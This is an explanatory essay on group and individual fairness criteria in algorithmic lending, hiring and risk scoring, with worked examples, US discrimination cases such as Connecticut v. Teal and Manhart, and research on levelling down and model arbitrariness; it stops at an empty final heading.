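# Group fairness criteria and the individuals they miss

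## What group fairness criteria measure and whom they can miss

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. A group fairness criterion requires some statistic about these decisions, such as the share of applicants accepted or the rate of mistakes, to be equal or nearly equal across demographic groups, for instance between men and women. Researchers have proposed many such criteria, and a few appear in regulation. Because all of them compare averages, a criterion can hold while some members of a group fare badly, including those who want something different from most of their group.

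### Three standard criteria

Take a lender. Write D = 1 if the lender approves an application, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and G for the applicant's group, A or B. *Demographic parity* requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires a lender that approves 40 per cent of applicants in group A to approve 40 per cent in group B, regardless of how many in each group would repay. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that when the two groups repay at different rates, this rule prevents even a lender with perfect foresight from approving exactly the people who would repay.

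Their alternative, *equalized odds*, compares like with like. Among people who would repay, the lender must approve both groups at the same rate, and likewise among people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

A lender with perfect foresight passes this test. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the half about people who would repay.

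*Predictive parity* turns the condition round. It requires that a "yes" carry the same meaning in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives a hiring example in which the men an employer hires must be as likely to be skilled as the women it hires.

These criteria can pull against one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a single identity. Let p be the share of a group for whom Y = 1, PPV the share of "yes" predictions that prove right, FPR the share of true "no" cases that the model marks "yes", and FNR the share of true "yes" cases that it misses. Then

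FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Her example was COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In her data from Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose, using invented figures, that a "high risk" label is correct 60 per cent of the time in both groups and that the score misses 40 per cent of reoffenders in both. The identity then forces a false positive rate of about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. The same conflict arose in the real dispute over COMPAS, in which the score's developer and the news organisation ProPublica were both right. The developer pointed out that the score satisfied predictive parity, while ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who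 did not reoffend.

So an institution has to make an ethical choice between criteria. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) links demographic parity to equal representation, and equal opportunity to the principle that qualified people should have the same chance whatever their group.

### Why institutions use them

Group fairness criteria are popular partly because they are easy to check. Equalized odds and predictive parity need three facts about each person: the group label, the decision and the eventual outcome. Demographic parity needs only the first two. An auditor doesn't need access to the model, which is often secret. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. It is harder to check because someone must first decide who counts as similar. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*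 (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives this difficulty as the reason individual fairness has been less common in applied work.

Checking a group criterion takes little arithmetic, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. Since July 2023 the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish audits of how sex and racial groups fare. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat any lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum ratio.

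But even group labels can be hard to obtain. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of these audits and found that missing demographic data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule.

The stronger argument for group statistics is that they expose disadvantage nobody could notice from a single case. European anti-discrimination law has relied on victims to sense that something is wrong and bring a claim. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that this fails with algorithms, because a person may never learn that a model put them at a disadvantage. A defendant who sees only their own high COMPAS score cannot detect the doubled error rate, which appears only across thousands of records.

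A lack of complaints is poor evidence that no applicant had a grievance. When PYMNTS published *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, New York City relied on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and the responsible department had received none. The state comptroller later judged the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

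### Two groups with an average of six

Suppose ten people rate a service from 1 to 10. The five in group A give 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the five in group B give 9, 9, 9, 2 and 1. Both groups average 6, so a criterion that compares average satisfaction is met exactly, even though two people in group B had a bad experience and nobody in group A did. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) defines a criterion of this general type, which compares the average benefit to people with a protected attribute and to people without it.

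Comparing the shares of members who score at least 5 reveals a gap that doesn't show up in the averages, with 100 per cent of group A reaching that score against 60 per cent of group B. But this works only because both unhappy people belong to the same group. If group A's scores were also 9, 9, 9, 2 and 1, the two groups would match on every statistic computed from their scores, including the average, the lowest score and the share scoring at least 5. Four people would then fare badly instead of two, and no comparison between the groups could reveal it. Finding them requires a comparison between individuals, such as a measure of inequality.

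The standard criteria use averages of ones and zeros. An approval rate is the average over a whole group, and an error rate is the average over part of a group.

### Three ways of being missed

We cannot tell what caused a score of 1 from the score alone. The person may have received a worse outcome than the rest of the group, wanted a different outcome from the rest, or faced a decision based on a group label that predicts that person badly.

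Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 70 in each group would repay. The lender decides every application by coin toss. On average, it approves half of each group, including half of those who would repay and half of those who would default, and 70 per cent of its approved borrowers in each group repay. All three standard criteria therefore hold on average, but in each group about 35 people who would have repaid are refused a loan while the other 35 get one.

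No bank lends by coin toss, but Hardt and colleagues describe a realistic relative. A lender with little data on one group may choose well among the applicants it understands and badly among the others. So long as the percentages match, demographic parity holds. (Equalized odds would catch this lender, because reliable payers in the poorly understood group would get fewer approvals.)

A decision process can satisfy a group fairness criterion and still treat some members of the group badly, by design or neglect. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) mention firms that are audited on how many minority candidates they interview and take less care over whether they invite the strongest ones. Such a firm can interview enough minority candidates while passing over the best. Dwork and colleagues add that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets, so a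 lender could treat women and men equally overall and still treat older women worse. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identified cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness themselves left certain subgroups significantly worse off.

Suppose that eight people in a group of ten want X and two want Y, and that a system gives X to all ten. Everyone receives the same outcome, but its *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for a particular person by that person's own preferences, differs among them. Let utility be 1 for the outcome a person wants and 0 for the other. The group's average utility is then 0.8. If a second group has the same split and everyone in it also receives X, its average is 0.8 too, so the two groups satisfy a criterion that requires equal average utility, even though the two people in each group who want Y have a utility of 0.

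Raising the average does not help the two who want Y. Suppose the system must treat everyone alike and gives X with probability q and Y otherwise. Average utility is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest when q = 1. The common rule with the highest average therefore leaves two people with nothing they want. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, a paper on language models, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) isolate this loss by taking the average utility members would enjoy if each got their favourite, here 1, and subtracting the best average that any common rule can reach, here 0.8. They call the difference "disagreement within the group". The loss averages 0.2 per person, but two people bear all of it. A system that knew who wanted Y could remove the loss entirely, but someone would first have to find out what people want.

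The two are examples of a *divergent individual*, a person whose preferences or satisfaction differ markedly from the average of their demographic group. The standard criteria do not account for such people, because they treat a favourable decision as equally good for everyone who receives it, which it often is not. A job offer may require a move that the candidate cannot make, and an approved loan may carry a rate that the borrower would rather refuse. The same label can also harm or help someone, depending on how it is used. Chouldechova notes that a "high risk" classification, which may bring a harsher penalty, can also bring help, as US federal courts have a risk score meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending.

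Mendez and Kampik give an everyday example in which five people each receive a large or small jacket, so the rate of favourable decisions is 100 per cent. One person with a large jacket would prefer a small one, and another with a small jacket would prefer a large one. Swapping would make both better off and nobody worse off, and the result would satisfy envy-freeness, the condition that nobody prefers another person's outcome to their own.

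Dwork and colleagues discuss an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income of just over $50,000. The bank Capital One used the group to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The description may fit the segment well on average but fit an individual badly, such as a 30-year-old parent who has just paid off a mortgage or lost a job. That visitor may want a card on good terms, like everyone else in the segment, but the prediction about them is wrong.

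Ignoring group labels can itself cause errors, as another example from Dwork and colleagues shows. In it, the most talented students in a minority tend to go into engineering, while the most talented in the majority tend to go into finance. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for economics graduates in both groups will find the majority's strongest candidates and miss the minority's, possibly while selecting from both groups at equal rates. Better information about each candidate's ability would help in both this example and the previous one, but hiding group membership would not.

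Different causes need different remedies. A reliable borrower who lost a coin toss needs consistent treatment, and the parent in the wrong market segment needs a more accurate prediction. Neither remedy would help the two people who want Y. When all ten receive X, similar people receive similar outcomes, so individual fairness holds. Envy-freeness also holds, because nobody else has the Y that these two would prefer.

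## A promotion test in Connecticut where the final results were even

In 1978 Connecticut gave a written test to employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors in its welfare department. Black candidates failed far more often than white candidates, but the state later promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a good result for a group defeats the claims of the members who lost out.

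### The test and the promotions

Winnie Teal, Rose Walker, Edith Latney and Grace Clark had held the supervisor's post provisionally for almost two years. To keep it, they first had to pass the test. The state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the test's effect on Black candidates, who had scored 6.7 points lower on average than white candidates. All four still failed, which ruled them out however well they had done the job.

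More than a year after the plaintiffs sued, and about a month before the trial, the state chose its supervisors from the people who had passed. It considered past performance, recommendations from the candidates' supervisors and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, though the state disputed that description.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
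|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Won promotion | 11 | 35 |
| Promotions as a share of those who passed | 42.3% | 17.0% |
| Promotions as a share of all who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% |

The final rate for each group is its pass rate multiplied by the promotion rate among those who passed:

Black candidates: 0.542 × 0.423 = 0.229

White candidates: 0.795 × 0.170 = 0.135

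Black candidates passed at about 68 per cent of the white rate, well short of the four-fifths rule. The 26 Black candidates who passed had about two and a half times the promotion rate of the white candidates who passed, which more than made up for the difference in pass rates. But the 22 Black candidates who failed had no chance of promotion.

### Why the total was no defence

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a rule that looks neutral can violate Title VII if it disproportionately excludes one group, whatever the employer intended. This doctrine is called *disparate impact*. The employee must first show a significant disparity, and the employer must then show that the rule is related to the job. Even if it is, the employee can win by proving that the employer used the rule as a pretext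 for discrimination.

Connecticut said that its employees had not shown any disparity. Its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that one component of the selection process had an adverse impact on Black candidates but the process as a whole did not.

Five of the nine justices rejected this defence. Justice Brennan, writing for them, relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids employers to classify workers in ways that deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race. An opportunity here means a chance to compete. If the test was unrelated to the job, it wrongly denied that chance to each person it excluded, and promoting other Black candidates did not restore it. Brennan cited an earlier case about a company that refused to hire women with preschool children. Women made up 75 to 80 per cent of the people it employed in the job concerned, but this was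 no defence against a claim by a mother it had turned away.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not hold that the four deserved promotion. Connecticut could still win by showing that the test measured skills a welfare supervisor needs.

The ruling also did not protect everyone who failed. A test unrelated to the job wrongs white and Black candidates in the same way, and 53 white candidates failed this one. Four white employees joined the lawsuit, but they relied on a state law that required promotion tests to be job-related. Only the Black candidates could bring the federal claim, because their group had the disproportionately low pass rate. The majority's protection for individuals therefore still depended on comparing groups, using pass rates on the test instead of final promotion results.

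Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought this incoherent. He agreed that Title VII aims to protect individuals, but argued that a disparate-impact claim uses group results to prove discrimination. When a test rejects a disproportionate number of Black candidates, a court may infer that it discriminated against a particular rejected candidate. If only one minority candidate had taken the test, there could be no disparate-impact claim. Powell argued that employees who rely on group figures cannot then stop the employer from answering with group figures for the whole process.

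Powell was right that the claim needs a group. At the white pass rate, about 38 Black candidates would have passed instead of 26, but these figures don't show which of the 22 who failed would have been among the extra 12. Still, the final total isn't necessarily the right group figure to use. The pass rates are evidence about the test, whereas the promotions reflect choices the state made later, with a lawsuit pending, and have no bearing on whether the test measured anything useful.

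Powell's practical objections are harder to dismiss. Employers might abandon tests or pay for expensive studies to justify them, and governments short of money might hire by quota. Powell also noted that an employer could avoid the ruling by combining the test score with other factors in one overall decision, which would leave no separate barrier to challenge. Only the final totals would then matter, and Connecticut could have matched the white promotion rate by promoting six or seven Black candidates instead of 11.

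The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and its partner federal agencies had already adopted a compromise. They normally declined to sue over one component of a selection process if the overall result showed no adverse impact. But they treated this "bottom line" as a way of choosing which cases to bring, and said that a rejected candidate could still go to court.

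### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

Four years before *Teal*, the U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar conflict over pension contributions in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. It paid equal monthly pensions to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary, but deducted 14.84 per cent more from women's pay to fund them because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more.

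Both sides accepted that the generalization was true. But many women die earlier than the average man, and such a woman took home less pay throughout her career and got nothing back for it in retirement. The majority held that "even a true generalization about the class" did not justify this treatment, because Title VII protects each individual, and the department would have charged her less if she had been a man.

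Chief Justice Burger's partial dissent centred on the fact that nobody could have identified her in advance. An employer can find out whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy labour, so it has no excuse for relying on the average, but it cannot find out when she will die. Burger thought that using reliable statistics was in that case as close to individual treatment as anyone could get, and that sex was the only objective measure for setting the charge.

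The majority's best answer was to compare sex with race. In 1973 a white baby in the United States could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9. By the department's reasoning, an employer could charge white workers more for their pensions, but no one thought Title VII allowed that. The accuracy of the statistics could not settle the matter, because Congress had ruled out certain characteristics, including sex, as grounds for treating workers differently. The majority added that part of the gap in life expectancy between men and women might come from men's heavier smoking, which a charge based on sex does not separate out.

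The department also argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men, because men as a group would pay for part of women's pensions. The arithmetic supports it. Suppose that everyone earns the same and that an average pension costs 100 units for a man and 114.84 for a woman. Spread over the whole workforce, the cost per person is

(10,000 × 100 + 2,000 × 114.84) / 12,000 = 102.47

Each man then pays about 2.5 per cent more than under separate rates, and each woman about 10.8 per cent less. This transfer remained after *Manhart*. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Women's greater longevity raises equality issue* reported critics' complaint that equal terms were also unfair, because men's contributions would help pay for women's longer retirements.

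The majority replied that all insurance works this way. Healthy employees subsidize the medical benefits of unhealthy ones, and unmarried workers subsidize the pensions of married ones. The department itself charged men and women the same for a death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer. The size of the pension subsidy was also uncertain, because the plan paid benefits to surviving spouses and men's wives tended to outlive them. Some outside groups warned that men would leave the plan if they had to pay more. But the department had charged equal contributions since 1975 and could not show that men had left in large numbers, presumably because leaving the plan meant leaving the job.

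The justices limited the victory by refusing to order refunds, because they feared that sudden liabilities would damage pension funds. They also said an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market. Burger found this odd, because insurers on that market could offer women less per month. The U.S. Supreme Court (1983) narrowed this exception in *Arizona v. Norris*, holding that an employer's own retirement plan may not pay women smaller monthly pensions for the same contributions.

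The employees in each dispute wanted the same thing. All four Connecticut employees wanted the supervisor's post, and any employee would rather pay less for the same pension. The courts therefore did not have to decide what an employer owes someone whose preferences differ from the rest of the group's. For example, a seriously ill woman might have preferred a lump sum to a pension for life, but equal contributions would not have given her that option.

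### The law in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Supreme Court has strengthened Title VII's protection of individuals, and the federal government has moved away from using group statistics to prove discrimination.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) concerned Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who applied for a management job. Her employer chose a lesbian woman, then demoted Ames and gave her old post to a gay man. Ames alleged deliberate discrimination, which lawyers call *disparate treatment*. The appeals court rejected her claim because it required majority-group employees, but not minority employees, to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority, and Ames had not done so. She could have used statistics showing a pattern of discrimination against heterosexual employees,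 or evidence that a gay person had made the decision.

All nine justices rejected the extra requirement, because Title VII gives every individual the same protection. They left the lower courts to decide whether Ames's claim should succeed. The ruling did not change *Teal*, which concerns neutral rules with unequal effects. According to a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the decision reaffirmed both the older disparate-impact cases and a colour-blind view of the Constitution, and the justices will probably soon have to decide whether the two are compatible.

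In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026 and called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. The office objected that the guidelines make employers liable for effects alone and push them towards race-based decisions, a concern close to Powell's fear of quotas. In its view, disparate-impact law should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of deliberate discrimination. Employees would have to show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would do less harm.

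On this reading, Winnie Teal would probably have lost because the office treats aptitude tests as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, not because of the final promotions. In 1982 Connecticut had to show that its test measured relevant skills, but under the office's approach the four employees would have had to show that the test had no plausible connection to the job.

The EEOC has been moving in the same direction. On 8 October 2026, it voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

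None of this overrules *Teal*. Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provisions, the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and a rejected candidate can still sue without the EEOC's help. Private suits matter all the more because the agency brings few cases itself. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 on substantive issues in the year to September 2026.

However, evidence may become harder to find. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending employers' reports on the demographic make-up of their workforces. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to oppose the plan. The reports can show that an employer has few Black supervisors. They could not have shown the disparity in Connecticut's test, because they count the people who hold jobs, not those who failed to get them.

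## A lender that sets a separate cut-off for each group

Connecticut evened out its promotion figures only after its test. A lender can even out its approval figures more directly by setting a different cut-off for each group. An invented example with eight applicants shows who gains and who loses.

Four people from group A apply for a loan, with credit scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80, and four from group B apply with scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70. Suppose each score is the person's percentage chance of repaying, and the lender breaks even at 65. Its expected profit on a loan is proportional to the score minus 65, so it can expect to earn 15 units by lending to someone with 80 and lose 5 by lending to someone with 60. A lender that cares only about profit sets one cut-off at 65 and approves two of the four in A and one of the four in B. To reach demographic parity, it can either lower B's cut-off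 to 55 or raise A's to 75.

| Cut-offs | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 for both | 70, 80 | 70 | 25 |
| A 65, B 55 | 70, 80 | 60, 70 | 20 |
| A 75, B 65 | 80 | 70 | 20 |

Lowering B's cut-off gives a loan to the B applicant with 60, while the A applicant with 60 is still refused. Raising A's cut-off takes the loan away from the A applicant with 70 and changes nobody else's decision. All eight want the same loan, so the example avoids complications such as job candidates wanting different employers.

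### Similar people, similar chances

The A applicant with 60 has an obvious complaint against the lower cut-off for B, and individual fairness makes it precise. In the definition that Dwork and colleagues proposed, a decision rule M gives each person x a probability of each outcome, written M(x). A number d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how far apart their probabilities are. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

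D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Because there are only two outcomes, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. Let d be the difference between their scores divided by 40, so that scores of 40 and 80 are at distance 1. Two applicants with the same score are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of approval. Both of the lender's new rules break this requirement, one at a score of 60 and the other at 70.

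Strictly speaking, the single cut-off also breaks the definition. Applicants with scores of 60 and 70 are only 0.25 apart, but their chances of approval are 0 and 1. The full definition requires the chance to rise gradually with the score, for instance from 0 at 40 to 1 at 80, so Dwork and colleagues use randomized decisions. Under that rule, the average chance of approval is 62.5 per cent in group A and 37.5 per cent in group B.

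No individually fair rule can produce a gap bigger than these 25 points. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest possible gap equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance one group's members would have to move for their scores to match the other group's. Here every B applicant would have to move up ten points, a distance of 0.25. If the two groups had the same scores, the distance would be zero and individual fairness would guarantee parity.

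When the scores differ, the two requirements collide. Let p(s) be the chance of approval for anyone with score s, whatever their group. Parity then requires

p(50) + p(60) + p(70) + p(80) = p(40) + p(50) + p(60) + p(70)

Three terms cancel, which leaves p(80) = p(40), so the strongest applicant must have the same chance of approval as the weakest. Unless a higher score can reduce someone's chances, everyone in between must have that chance too, and the lender can only approve everyone, refuse everyone or hold a lottery. Since the eight scores average 60, below the break-even point, the lender's cheapest option is to lend to nobody.

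Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a more general argument about methods that adjust a finished model's predictions. If the predictions differ between groups, any adjustment that achieves parity has to depend on group membership, so some people with identical predictions receive different results. Allowing results to differ by a constant multiple of the difference in predictions does not help, because that difference is zero. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) compares a strict definition of individual fairness with a looser one that allows different outcomes for people who match in everything except their group. It finds that the choice of definition affects whether individual fairness is compatible with the most accurate rule that achieves parity.

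One response would be to give up parity and keep individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with the example of a lender that shows one loan advert to people with strong credit and a less generous one to people with weak credit. A minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, and nine tenths of its members have weak credit. The same number of people in the majority have weak credit, but they make up only a tenth of that group. A lender hostile to the minority can replace the less generous advert with an insulting one, which drives away nine tenths of the minority and a tenth of the majority without treating similar people differently.

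Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise for when society wants parity. The lender must treat similar people similarly within each group, but may depart from this rule between groups as far as parity requires. Their method matches members of one group to nearby members of the other. In a simplified version, the lender would pair each B applicant with the A applicant who scored ten points more and copy the decision. The B applicant with 60 would be approved because the A applicant with 70 was, the same result as lowering B's cut-off to 55. The A applicant with 60 would still be rejected, and so would lose the protection that individual fairness offered.

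### Parity by taking loans away

Raising A's cut-off is an example of *levelling down*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes this as making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else, and traces it to the way developers choose models. Demographic parity does not specify how high the approval rates should be, so developers pick the most accurate model whose rates are close enough to equal. Changing the doubtful decisions, in both groups, reduces accuracy the least.

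In the example, the two doubtful applicants are each 5 points from the break-even score, so both routes to parity cost the lender the same. If the A applicant had scored 68 instead of 70, refusing that person would cost only 3 units, while approving the B applicant with 60 would still cost 5. A lender that cared only about profit and parity would then level down by refusing the A applicant.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same behaviour in real software. They ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on a standard dataset about the incomes of American adults, and enforced three group criteria in turn. Each time, the gap closed partly because the rate fell for the better-off group. That group was men under demographic parity and equal opportunity, and women when the criterion was the share of true "no" cases that the model classified correctly. Developers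 can easily overlook such losses because fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, which is zero for both of the lender's new rules.

Some fairness methods narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite computer vision research by Zietlow and colleagues in which most methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group. In cancer screening, that would mean missing more cancers in every group.

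Levelling down also happens outside software. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which left Black residents with equal treatment but no public pool. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). But withdrawing a benefit from everyone can help the excluded group. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and the gay and lesbian community there saw this as support for their cause.

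Scarcity can also justify making an applicant worse off. If the lender had money for only three loans, it could approve the A applicant with 80 and the B applicant with 70, then toss a coin for the third loan between the A applicant with 70 and the B applicant with 60. Each group would then get one and a half loans on average. The coin toss would lower the A applicant's chance of a loan from 100% to 50% and raise the B applicant's from zero to 50%. The lender that raises A's cut-off can't appeal to scarcity, since it makes two loans where it used to make three.

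As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates. For example, a regulator could require the lender to approve at least half of each group. The lender would then have to lower B's cut-off, and raising A's would not help it comply. In tests on the income data, this approach closed the gap without levelling down, but it typically lost more accuracy than standard methods did for the same degree of equality.

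Minimum rates have two further weaknesses in lending. More approvals do not always help borrowers, because two in five people with a score of 60 will default, and some of them may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. A minimum rate is also still a group statistic, so the lender could meet it by approving the B applicant with 50 and refusing the one with 60.

### Same parity, different people refused

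The lender's two ways of reaching parity produce the same gap and the same profit, but the A applicant with a score of 70 and the B applicant with a score of 60 both get loans under one rule and neither does under the other. The lender's stated aims give it no reason to prefer either rule.

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023; later retitled *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*) shows that fairness requirements can create this kind of tie. In its simplest example, one cut-off is clearly the most accurate. Limiting the difference in error rates between groups rules out that cut-off, and two others then tie for best. People whose scores lie between those two get a different decision depending on which one the developer happens to pick.

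They then looked for the problem in real data, using 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam to predict whether students would score high or low in humanities. They trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random steps in training, and applied several fairness methods to each. In the best corrected models, the average difference in error rates between racial groups fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67 to 66 per cent. But with two of the methods, the scores of about half the students varied much more from one seed to the next, while the other half's scores became more stable.

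In one experiment on student performance, the original models mostly agreed, but after the correction, the predictions for 20 per cent of students were comparable to a coin flip. The effect depends on the correction method, since another method produced models that agreed on 90 per cent of the students in the exam data.

Long and colleagues also proved that equal accuracy across groups sets no useful limit on such disagreement. Suppose the lender has eight applicants, four in each group, and four models to choose from. Each model is wrong about one person in each group, and no two models are wrong about the same person. All four models satisfy equal accuracy, because each is 75 per cent accurate for both groups, but every applicant gets a wrong decision from one of them.

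Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of many models. On the exam data, averaging 30 models reduced the variation to the level of the uncorrected models and kept the gap between groups small. But they could not prove that averaging always preserves group fairness, and training a large model 30 times takes a lot of computing. Averaging also does not give a reason for the decision. If the lender averages its two parity rules, the A applicant with 70 and the B applicant with 60 each get 0.5, and the lender still has to decide whether to approve them.

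*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models that disagree, reports that fairness constraints can increase arbitrariness but don't always, since averaging can often reduce it while preserving fairness. It describes arbitrary decisions as most worrying where people have no equivalent alternative. A borrower whom one bank arbitrarily refuses can try another, but that helps little if the banks all use the same model. Some demographic groups may also face more arbitrary decisions than others, since several studies cited in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found more disagreement about their members.

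Even an audit of a single finished model may be less stable than it seems. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) keeps the model, the records and the analyst's choices fixed, and finds that the audit's verdict can change with only the numerical conditions under which a computer runs the model.

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that arbitrariness is a particular problem for lenders because American credit laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require them to justify their decisions. Rejected applicants can do something about a low income or a missed payment, but they can't do anything about a decision that depended on a random seed.

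### Whether equal scores mean equal merit

When the A applicant with a score of 60 complains, they assume that 60 means the same in both groups. But the score may underestimate group B. B applicants with 60 might repay 70 per cent of the time, for example, because the score leaves out something they do well, such as paying rent on time. Lowering their cut-off would then correct a mistake and raise the lender's profit.

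The harder case is a score that predicts repayment correctly but reflects past injustice. Schwöbel and Remmers describe a bank that lends only to wealthy people. Its decisions are highly accurate, because wealthy borrowers can draw on other income if an investment fails. But someone from a poorer family never gets the loan that might have started a business. If group B's lower scores arise this way, two in five B applicants who score 60 really do default. Lowering the cut-off for B costs the lender money, so the case for it has to be moral.

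In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the two kinds of fairness rarely conflict once an institution has settled such questions. He imagines a college that concludes that disadvantage has lowered one group's scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The college can then treat an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group who scored 1600.

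The same step resolves the lender's dilemma. If the lender decides that disadvantage has lowered each B applicant's score by ten points, their adjusted scores are 50, 60, 70 and 80, the same as group A's. A cut-off of 65 on the adjusted scores approves two people in each group and gives applicants with the same adjusted score the same decision. The original rule now looks unfair to the B applicant with 60, whom it refused while approving an equally deserving A applicant with 70. If the lender instead believes that the gap reflects free choices, it has no reason to adjust the scores, and the case for parity is much weaker.

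Binns is right that the formal conflict depends on how one measures similarity, but people can still disagree about the size of the adjustment. With an adjustment of three points instead of ten, the B applicant with 60 rises only to 63 and is still refused. A flat adjustment is also based on a group average, so it gives ten points to a B applicant from a rich family and none to an A applicant who grew up poor. Another of Binns's examples avoids this by using a fact about the person, since a candidate who took an exam in a second language may be more able than a native speaker with the same mark.

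Binns points out that individual fairness also relies on generalizations. It gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, which makes it a kind of group fairness with very small groups. An applicant whose poor credit history came from a one-off illness will look like any other applicant with that history unless the lender records the illness.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledged from the start that justifying the similarity measure is among the hardest parts of their approach. They expected it to be only society's best approximation and wanted it to be public, so that people could challenge and improve it. A regulator might impose the measure, or a civil rights organization might propose it. Binns describes later attempts to learn a measure from data or from the judgements of a panel of ethics experts. A measure learned from data may reproduce past injustice, and experts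 may disagree.

Ordinary people seem to like the idea of individual fairness but share the doubts about measuring it. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) used a credit-rating model to explain eight fairness measures to 18 people without a background in AI. Nine ranked an individual measure first, seven preferred a group measure applied to finer subgroups such as young women, and two chose one for broad groups. Nobody ranked demographic parity, the most widely used group criterion, first. Five participants worried that the way similarity is quantified could be biased. The sample was small and had an average age of 28, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public, but they do show that demographic parity is not an obvious choice to the people it affects.

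### Methods that pursue both

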